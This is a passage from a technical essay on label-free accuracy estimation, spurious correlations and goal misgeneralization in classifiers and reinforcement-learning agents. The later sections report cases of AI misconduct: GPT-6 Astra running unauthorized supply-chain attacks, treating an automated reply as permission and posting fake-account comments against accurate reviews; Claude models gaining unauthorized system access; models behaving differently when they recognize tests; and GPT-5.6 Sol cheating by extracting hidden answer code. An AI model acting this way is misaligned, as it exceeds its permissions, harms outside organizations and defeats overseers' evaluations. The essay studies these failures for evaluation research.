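The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7.

Three of the datasets have strong spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the spurious features are race and sex. For each dataset, the target contained only the group on which models usually do worst: waterbirds on land, blond men and ill women. The table compares the results with those on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted photographs, and NICO++, in which the backgrounds change.

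| Dataset | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Dispersion | COT | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.746 |
| NICO++ | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 | 0.802 | 0.844 | 0.705 |
| Waterbirds | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 | 0.475 | −0.960 | 0.059 |
| CelebA | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0.602 | −0.922 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | 0.782 | −0.786 | −0.248 |

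Agreement is Baek and colleagues' method. Dispersion groups the target inputs by the model's predicted class and measures how far apart the groups are in the model's feature space. COT (confidence optimal transport) compares the mix of classes the model predicts on the target data with the true mix in the source data.

Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C and on NICO++. One was effective on Waterbirds, one on CheXpert and none on CelebA. Waterbirds and NICO++ both involve a change of background, so a new background alone does not make the estimators fail. The researchers think NICO++ is easier because its shift mostly changes how the images look and has less effect on how appearance relates to the label.

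The averages slightly overstate the contrast. COT and a variant of it assume that the mix of classes hardly changes, but every image in these worst-group targets has the same correct label. If half of the source images show waterbirds and the target contains only waterbirds, a model that gets half of the target wrong will match the source mix exactly, so COT will rank it above a perfect model, which answers "waterbird" every time. This probably explains correlations as low as −0.960, and the researchers say that the comparison may be unfair to these two methods. A third method, based on energy scores, had a negative correlation even on CIFAR-10-C. Without these three, the averages are 0.90 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.86 for NICO++, but only 0.34 for Waterbirds, 0.36 for CelebA and −0.20 for CheXpert.

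The researchers blame confident errors. Models trained on CelebA have learned to associate blond hair with women, so they tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond. ATC's low correlations fit this explanation. Garg and colleagues' theorem guarantees that ATC works on the two-feature model even if the target contains only misaligned inputs, so networks trained on these datasets probably don't meet the theorem's conditions.

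To check that spurious correlation was responsible, the researchers ran a control on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They took one category at a time as the target, so all its images again had the same correct label, but there was no strong spurious correlation. Averaged over five methods, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, compared with averages of 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert for the same methods.

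This makes it unlikely that a single-class target alone caused the failures. But PACS also has different images, more classes and a different kind of shift, so the control does not isolate the effect of the spurious correlation. A cleaner experiment would train the same models on the same kinds of images with and without the correlation.

### How much the rankings show

The exceptions in *ODP-Bench* are hard to use because, without target labels, a practitioner would not know which method to trust, or even whether to reverse its ranking. The difference of confidences did well on Waterbirds (correlation 0.825), but on CheXpert it tended to rank better models lower (−0.752). Dispersion did well on CheXpert, but its correlation was −0.850 on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments.

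Chance may also partly explain the exceptions. *ODP-Bench* has 30 models for each of the three datasets, but they come from six combinations of architecture and pretraining, each with five random seeds. If models that differ only in their seed behave alike, the rank correlation depends mostly on how a method ranks those six combinations. Ranking six items at random gives a correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The target sets are also small, with 642 images for Waterbirds, 661 for CheXpert and 180 for CelebA.

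A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the errors. If three models have true accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40%, estimates of 80%, 85% and 90% give a perfect correlation but are at least 50 points too high. If the true accuracies are 29%, 30% and 31%, estimates of 31%, 30% and 29% give a correlation of −1 but are never off by more than 2 points. The order matters for choosing among models, but designers who want to know whether their one agent has gone wrong need an accurate estimate, so the absolute errors in Garg and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to them.

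Another limitation is that the target contains only the worst group. A target in deployment would usually include ordinary cases too, and someone who could already separate out the worst group would know where to look for the failure. The three datasets also may not represent spurious correlations in general. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared how well various training methods protect against spurious features and found that results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

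The high scores on the other datasets are weak evidence that estimators can handle proxies. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. On such benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also tend to have higher target accuracy, and the agreement method relies on this pattern.

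A correlation between source and target accuracy can hide a group of examples on which models fail. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this correlation often results from averaging over very different examples. As MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains, they trained thousands of models and looked for target examples that the models with the best source accuracy got wrong. They also separated out examples that are hard to classify. An agreement line fitted to a whole target set could therefore predict average accuracy well but miss a group on which the models with the best source accuracy perform worst.

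The pattern can also reverse for a whole target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with handwritten digits whose color predicts the label in training. When the models fitted many wrong training labels, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. Stopping training before the models fitted those labels restored the usual pattern.

### Swapped labels in image segmentation

*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the cleaner experiment that *ODP-Bench* lacks. It studies segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. In its version of Waterbirds, each pixel belongs to a landbird, a waterbird or the background. A network that uses the background as a proxy can trace the bird's outline correctly and still label the bird as the wrong type. This is similar to goal misgeneralization because the network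 remains competent at outlining the bird but gives it the wrong label.

They trained networks on two mixtures of images. In the balanced mixture, each of the four combinations of bird and background had 615 images. In the correlated one, 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background, which left 62 landbirds on water and 62 waterbirds on land among 2,458 images. The test set had 642 images of each combination. They repeated the experiment with cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, and used two architectures and four training methods.

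The measure of failure was the flip rate, the share of true bird pixels that a network labeled as the wrong type of bird. For a convolutional network with standard training, the flip rate rose from 5.7% with balanced training to 12.6% with correlated training. The share of bird pixels that it mistook for background rose much less, from 2.6% to 4.0%. Two of the training methods were meant to reduce reliance on the background, but the convolutional network's flip rate was still 11.7% with each. The results for cats and dogs were less consistent. The convolutional network's flip rate rose from 8.4% to 11.6%, while a transformer's rose only from 2.5% to 3.3%, and with one training method it fell.

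Achara and colleagues then tried to find the flips without labels. For each pixel, they took the probabilities of the two bird types, $p_1$ and $p_2$, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k}{p_1+p_2},\qquad r=-\tilde p_1\log\tilde p_1-\tilde p_2\log\tilde p_2.$$

The score is 0.69 if the network assigns both types equal probability, 0.33 if it assigns one type a probability of 90%, and 0.06 at 99%. An image's flip risk is the average score over the pixels the network labels as bird.

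They sorted the test images by flip risk and divided them into ten equal groups. Flips were close to zero in the groups with the lowest risk and rose sharply in the group with the highest. This held for both datasets, both architectures and all four training methods. After correlated training, however, flips also appeared in groups with lower risk, so reviewing only the riskiest tenth of the images would miss some flips.

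Uncertainty may have remained here because the correlated training set still contained 124 birds on unusual backgrounds. A network that relied entirely on the background would make confident errors on all of them, which training penalizes heavily. Training therefore favored networks that still used the bird itself to some extent, as in case A of the two-feature example. Partial use of both features also seems to be common. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why linear classifiers rely on spurious features even in easy tasks, and according to Garg and colleagues, such classifiers typically also give positive weight to the intended feature.

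*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) offers a related explanation, that a trained network classifies the typical images in Waterbirds by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, using details of the individual images. Kumar found that applying the same small change to every input flips the network's answers on the exceptions far more often than on the typical images. This method looks for exceptions among the training images, so it finds none if the proxy fits every training image.

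CelebA's training set also contains some blond men, so a few exceptions in training do not guarantee useful uncertainty. But the two studies measured different things, and both results could hold for the same networks. Achara and colleagues compared images within one model, using a test set that included all four combinations. Their flip-risk score only requires the model to be less certain about misleading images than about ordinary ones. The *ODP-Bench* ranking depends on whether models that are more accurate on blond men are also more confident about them. The flip-risk score also does not estimate accuracy, because it does not specify how many errors a given level of risk implies.

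Achara and colleagues did not test a perfect correlation, but training sets for such a test already exist. To compare training methods, *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) removed every example that contradicted the proxy from the training data of Waterbirds and CelebA. The same data could show whether any uncertainty remains without such examples. There may be none, at least when the proxy is easy to learn. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models relied almost exclusively on simple spurious features such as background brightness, and worst-group accuracy was below 10% in several cases.

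### From spurious features to proxy goals

A classifier that detects water instead of waterbirds has learned a proxy, like the agent that runs to the wall. The tests show that such a classifier can be confidently wrong, and an agent might be too. But estimators have advantages in these tests that they would not have with an agent, such as a correct label for every source input and target inputs that do not depend on the model's answers.

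The numbers do not transfer from classifiers to reinforcement learning agents. Standard training pushes a classifier's probabilities toward the frequencies of the labels, so they are informative about its accuracy on the source distribution. Reinforcement learning instead pushes an agent toward actions that earn reward. An agent can give an action a probability of 99% because that action has earned slightly more reward than the others, so this probability need not be the chance that the action is correct.

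Averaging over single actions can hide an agent's uncertainty as well as its errors. For example, a CoinRun episode might have 200 actions, of which only 10 depend on whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the wall. An agent that gives its chosen action a probability of 50% on those 10 and 99% on the other 190 would still have an average confidence of about 97%.

The segmentation score avoids this by excluding the background pixels and comparing only the two types of bird. Achara and colleagues could design it that way because they already knew which two labels the network might confuse. To build a similar score for an agent, designers would need to know which goals it might have learned and when those goals require different actions.

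## Experiments with agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers designed the levels in CoinRun and a few simple mazes, so they know which goals an agent might have learned and where those goals conflict. This lets them compare a label-free signal with what the agent then did. In the most direct check, the agent's uncertainty was a poor signal. It rose mostly after the agent had missed the coin, and asking for help at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain.

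### What the CoinRun agents pursued

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here uses two networks with shared lower layers. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts from the same screen how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's predictions to evaluate the actor's choices. The critic is the closest thing a CoinRun agent has to a built-in accuracy estimate, because after training it predicts success on new levels without receiving any reward.

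The researchers compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from various stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic therefore predicts success for an agent at the end of a level, even if the agent has run past the only reward.

In training, going to the wall and moving right as far as possible led to the same behavior. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

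An observer could notice this mismatch without knowing the reward, because the agent walks away from the place its own critic rates most highly. But there is no such mismatch at a displaced coin, because both networks favor moving on, just as two classifiers that rely on the same proxy give the same wrong answer.

The coin may still have had some influence on the actor. An agent that ignores coins still touches some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. In the two-feature example, this would correspond to a small but nonzero weight on the intended feature.

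### Other proxies

In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse was trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere during testing, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. Agents trained with a larger region were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

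Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but correct generalization if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The agent's confidence and the screens are the same in both cases, so no label-free estimate could be right in both.

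In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up a key each time. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Much of the time, though, the wrong goal slowed the agent down but didn't stop it from opening every chest. An accuracy score that only recorded whether the agent had opened every chest could therefore miss the wrong goal in many episodes, even with correct labels.

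### A score for goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal-directedness compares how well a trajectory fits two explanations, an agent pursuing a goal and a device following a fixed rule. In their gridworld, the agent explanation allows any accessible square to be the goal, with equal prior weight. The agent takes the best action toward its goal, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it moves at random, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$:

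$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)=\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid R)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The device explanation allows for random moves in the same way. A device observes only whether the cell in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and its rule gives one action for each case. The table shows the results for the four scripted behaviors. Lower values in the middle columns mean a better fit.

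| Script | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The random script makes 50 moves, each in one of four directions. Pure chance would give any such sequence a value of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, and the device explanation gives the same value. So the low score in the last row means that neither explanation beats chance, not that the script behaves much like a device.

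The score does not separate the right goal from the wrong one, but the same formulas can also give a probability for each possible goal:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

A few walks from different starting points would point to the square where the goal used to be. Whether that is the wrong square depends on what the designers want.

The scripts were goal-directed by design, whereas a trained network might behave erratically in unfamiliar conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that its behavior can be fairly consistent. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and color in small mazes. Some agents learned one object, and others learned one and then another. Each agent then played 100 episodes with every possible pair of 24 objects,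 including colors and shapes that never appeared in training. If an agent has consistent preferences, one can give each object a score $s$ such that

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not reward consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this result is good evidence that these agents carried something like a stable goal into new mazes. It also supports the assumption behind inverse reinforcement learning that one reward function can describe an agent's behavior in many environments.

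These agents tended to follow shape more than color, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem, so it's hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will pursue. But Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They report that it works well, even for kinds of training it was not fitted to. The model needs no labels for the new mazes, but it does need records of how other agents behaved in them. Designers would still have to compare the predicted preferences with what they want the agent to pursue.

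### Letting the agent ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing label-free estimators on a misgeneralizing agent. The researchers trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and another, the expert, on levels with displaced coins. The ordinary agent then played the levels with displaced coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask, running each on 1,000 levels. A better rule should lead the agent to more coins for the same number of requests.

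Five of the rules used the actor's output. Depending on the rule, the agent asked for help when the probability or logit of its most likely action was low, when the probability or logit of the action it had sampled was low, or when the entropy of its action probabilities was high. The agent collected more coins with each of these rules than without help, even when it rarely asked, and the five rules did not differ significantly.

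The expert knows where to go and would be useful at almost any moment, so this improvement doesn't show that uncertainty detects the wrong goal. Asking for help at random is a fairer comparison, and it did significantly better than all five uncertainty rules. Timing seems to be the reason. Under the uncertainty rules, the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Random requests are spread over the whole level. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once during ten steps near the coin.

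Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map ordinary training screens close to a central point and flags screens that land far from it. One version used raw screens and did barely better than the uncertainty rules. The other used the agent's features, taken from the layer before its output. This version did about as well as random requests, but its requests were unrelated to whether a displaced coin was in view.

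To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two more networks to decide when to ask for help, using the test levels and the true reward. Both did far better than every other rule, and better than the expert playing alone. The network that received raw screens asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never otherwise. The network that received only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often are and the expert's advice on jumping is useful.

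Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent gives the intended feature zero weight, and Rosenfeld and Garg's critic would probably miss the failure too. But the evidence is indirect, since a network trained to earn reward may ignore information that is present but hard to use. A better test would be to train a simple classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is in view.

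### What the requests imply for ATC

One of Trinh and colleagues' results comes close to an ATC estimate, although they ran neither ATC nor a TDS test. They set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help on very nearly 20% of the steps in the test levels, and other percentiles gave equally close matches. ATC also sets its threshold at a percentile of the source scores, chosen to match the source error rate. If the share of scores below the threshold is always the same in the target as in the source, ATC returns the source error rate. An agent that chose the wrong action on 2% of training steps would get an estimate of about 2% on the test levels, no matter how many coins it ran past.

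The expert's help changed what happened in the test levels, which weakens this comparison. An agent that asks for help at the wall may be led back to the coin, which ends the episode. Without help, it may stay at the wall until time runs out. If it gets there after 200 steps of a 1,000-step level, it spends 80% of the episode at the wall, where its uncertainty is highest, so an average over the whole episode could show a large drop in estimated accuracy.

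An estimator might detect a trace of the failure in complete, unaided episodes, but too late to prevent the mistake. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes there is no coin to find. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the coin at the wall, so it never learned what to do there afterwards.

If that is right, the trace appears only when the episode continues past the point where it would have ended in training. An assistant that books the wrong flight and stops would leave no trace. In CoinRun, the trace would also add little to what designers can already see, because a level runs to its time limit only if the agent never touched the coin. Uncertainty at the wall would not prove that the goal is wrong either, since an agent that had learned to pursue the coin but could not reach it might also end up stuck and uncertain.

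The prospects for a TDS test are mixed. The network that asked for help only when a coin was in view shows that the screens contain the information such a test would need. But Deep SVDD largely failed to detect it in the same screens, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. A sound TDS learner would have to detect displaced coins if its hypothesis class included the rule "go to the coin", but learners with such guarantees are too slow for networks that process images.

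*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, compares 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, using a benchmark of 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, was again among the strongest. Rules based on the agent's output probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. The benchmark's version of CoinRun makes levels harder instead of moving the coin, so it mostly tests loss of skill.

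To choose a threshold without access to the expert or the test levels, Danesh and colleagues simulate the test on training levels. The trained agent plays the expert, and a weaker agent, trained on only a few levels, asks it for help. They decide how weak to make this agent by using the trained agent's actual average reward on the test levels, which is the number a label-free estimator is supposed to provide. They argue that test performance can't be predicted without some such knowledge. The weaker agent does worse because it lacks skill, so its uncertainty may be a poor guide to that of a skilled agent with the wrong goal. CoinRun was one of only two environments where replacing the simulation with the real test conditions clearly improved the results.

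### Reading the policy

Designers can sometimes find a wrong goal before any shift by reading the agent's policy. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose policies are decision trees, which choose each action through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Marton's method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning, so people can read the policy the agent uses. Other methods train a neural network and then fit a readable tree to its behavior, but the tree often performs much worse than the network, so reading it may reveal little about the original policy.

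Marton tested a decision-tree agent on DistShift, a small grid in which the agent has to get around lava to reach a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained no rule for finding the goal. It had learned to avoid lava and keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the wall-following rule would suggest. After retraining with random positions, it solved the new grids, and its new tree included rules for recognizing and entering the goal.

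Reading the tree required a person who knew the task, but no target data or labels. But an agent that gets stuck has also lost some of its skill, so this is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun. The policy was also easy to read, because each question in the tree was about one object in one of the nine cells around the agent. Marton notes that trees suit environments made of distinct categories like these, whereas a CoinRun agent has to work from pixels.

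### Training on levels where the goals conflict

The most reliable remedy is to include levels where the goals conflict in training, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of levels. The share needed depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds, with such levels making up between zero and 10% of training, and 100% for comparison. In the first gridworld, the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay, and in the second it was a dish that usually held the cheese. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. With ordinary training, agents pursued the dish until about 1% of levels separated it from the cheese, and they pursued the corner and the keys until the share of conflicting levels reached about 10%.

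Labeled data can reveal these failures even when they include too few informative examples for ordinary training to prevent them. If 1% of 10,000 training levels have cheese away from the corner, the agent's results on those 100 levels show that it goes to the corner instead of the cheese. This hardly lowers its average training score, but reweighting its errors on the training levels would correctly predict that it will fail when such levels become common.

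To prevent the failure when distinguishing levels are rare, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret. An agent's regret on a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return (total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less) and the return its policy $\pi$ achieves:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax-regret training minimizes a policy's highest regret over all available levels. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare the level was in the original training data. Minimizing regret works better here than maximizing the lowest return, because on an unsolvable level every policy has a low return but zero regret.

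In practice, the researchers used a program that keeps choosing training levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with displaced cheese soon dominate its training. In the corner maze, agents trained with any version of this method found the cheese when only 1% of the original levels placed it away from the corner. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and was given the best possible return for each one, worked in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of goal-separating levels the researchers tested. When no original level separated the goals, it worked only if the edits could create levels that did.

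Outside a gridworld, the best possible return on a level may be unknown. A more practical version of the method estimates regret by comparing the agent's current return with the highest return it achieved on that level during training. If the agent has always ignored the goal there, both returns are low, so its estimated regret is low too. As with classifiers that share a proxy, the comparison misses the mistake because both sides make it. This probably helps explain why, in the keys-and-chests game, ordinary training did better than the level-editing method with these estimates.

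Designers can use minimax-regret training without knowing the proxy in advance, but they need access to levels where the proxy fails and a reward that is correct on those levels. In a maze, a line of code provides that reward, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real-world rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

### Choosing between two rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal in *CoinRun* without any reward from the new levels. Their concept extrapolation algorithm resembles Lee and colleagues' DivDis but learns different reward functions instead of different classifiers. It first used training screens with and without a reward, then unlabeled screens from the first 50 steps of 50 test levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin.

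A person then looked at two images, each typical of what one candidate reward scored highly, and chose the one with the coin. The agent trained further on test levels using the learned reward that matched the chosen image. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, with no human choice. They tested all agents on 50,000 levels with displaced coins.

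| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

More than half of the coins lie in the path of an agent that just moves right, so the standard agent's 59.1% is not evidence that it pursued them. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent with the chosen reward turned back for a coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the far wall.

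The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is an overstatement, since the agent still misses the coin in 28% of levels. The paper does not report how an agent trained with the true reward on the same levels would do, so it's unclear how many of these misses come from a lack of skill. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check how it arrived at such a convenient pair of candidates.

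The prudent agent hedges between the goals, much like a classifier that minimizes Stavropoulos's benchmark. Hedging hurts performance less in CoinRun than in the two-feature example, because an agent can often collect a coin on its way to the right, whereas a classifier has to give one answer. The person's choice added another six points. The same choice could help evaluate the standard agent, which would score well under the reward for moving right and poorly under the reward for getting the coin. Both scores were computed from unlabeled screens, and one answer from a person would determine which score to use.

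## Language models and deployed agents

In CoinRun, a person could choose between two candidate goals because the researchers already knew what they were. Language models do so many kinds of task that nobody can list every goal that would fit their training. In an early, harmless example of goal misgeneralization from 2022, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with sample conversations in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before it answered. When the researchers gave Gopher an expression without unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. The samples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before answering.

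Newer models also work as agents that take long series of actions with tools such as a web browser or command line. Estimators and certificates rely on conditions that these agents don't meet.

### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

As in CoinRun, an agent's actions help determine what it sees next, so an estimator cannot treat the target as fixed. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of situations that arise when policy $\pi$ is in control. The agent's error rate is then

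$$\text{err}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\pi(s)\neq f^*(s)]\big].$$

An agent's policy determines both what it does in each situation and how often each situation comes up. Situations recorded while a person or an earlier agent was in control therefore come from a different distribution, which may leave out the situations where the new agent fails.

A small error rate can grow quickly in this way. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of the situations on its usual path, and one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where everything it does is wrong. Over 100 steps, the average share of wrong actions is

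$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big)\approx 37\%.$$

An estimator that saw only the usual path could correctly report an error rate of 1% there and miss nearly all of the failure.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) retells an example from Shah and colleagues that has this structure. An agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and its goal became to chop them down as fast as possible. In new environments, it destroyed the forest. Its first few chops there could look just like good ones, and its inputs would show bare land only after it had cut down the trees.

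Language-model agents also write text that they or other people read later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software that it had no authority to touch. The model often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. In those cases, the model acted on an input that its own question had produced.

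In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. This is a different problem for an evaluator, because people use such reviews to decide whether code is safe, and an agent that can influence the reviews can also influence the labels.

Designers can partly solve these problems by collecting unlabeled data from the agent's own runs. But the data apply only to that version of the agent in that environment, and collecting them outside a simulation requires letting the agent act in the real world. Actions within a run also depend on one another, so a thousand actions from one run are much weaker evidence than one action from each of a thousand runs.

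### Rare errors

A TDS learner's guarantee limits the share of wrong answers to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a million actions may include 10,000 errors, and nothing in the guarantee prevents all of them from being grave. Let $c(s)$ be the harm that a wrong action does in situation $s$, and $c_{\max}$ its largest value. The average harm per action satisfies only

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi(s)\neq f^*(s)]\big]\le\epsilon\,c_{\max}.$$

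If the worst error wastes a million minutes of people's work, this limit is 10,000 minutes, or about a week, per action. A learner could weight errors by their harm instead of counting them equally, but someone who knows what the designers want to avoid would have to supply the weights.

Grave errors can be very rare. During cybersecurity evaluations, models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity, a rate of one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Counting each incident as one error would change the average accuracy by 0.00004 percentage points, far less than any estimator in the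 earlier tests could detect.

Random checks would also require a large sample. If errors occur independently at a rate $p$, an evaluator needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At one in 2.3 million, that means reviewing about 6.9 million transcripts. Anthropic's search was feasible because its staff knew what these incidents looked like and could filter for public web addresses. The filter could have missed a rare failure that left no such address. Claude may also share blind spots with the models it was reviewing, as two classifiers can when they rely on the same proxy, although it did recognize the four known cases.

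Tests with agents are often much smaller than this, because each run takes many steps. In the exercise that led to its own incident in July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, or about 17 runs per model if they were split equally. A model that stayed within its limits in all 17 could still break them in up to 16% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

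### Tests that a model recognizes

An unlabeled sample is useful only if it represents the conditions in which designers will use the model. A test may not represent those conditions if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Running more of these tests gives a more precise estimate of how often the model breaks its limits when it detects a test, but does not reduce the difference between that rate and the rate in ordinary use.

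A model that always respects its limits and one that respects them only in tests will produce the same test results, as with the perfect proxy in CoinRun. Evaluators could tell the two apart only in situations that the second model does not recognize as tests.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were of some use for comparing models, even if the rates they measured were misleading.

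Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. An action that would have been acceptable in the simulation then affected a real organization.

Help Net Security reports that AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results on GPT-6 Astra. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

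METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, raised a related concern when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this meant more serious problems would probably be visible too. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to hide it instead of behaving better.

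### Scoring skill and objective separately

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

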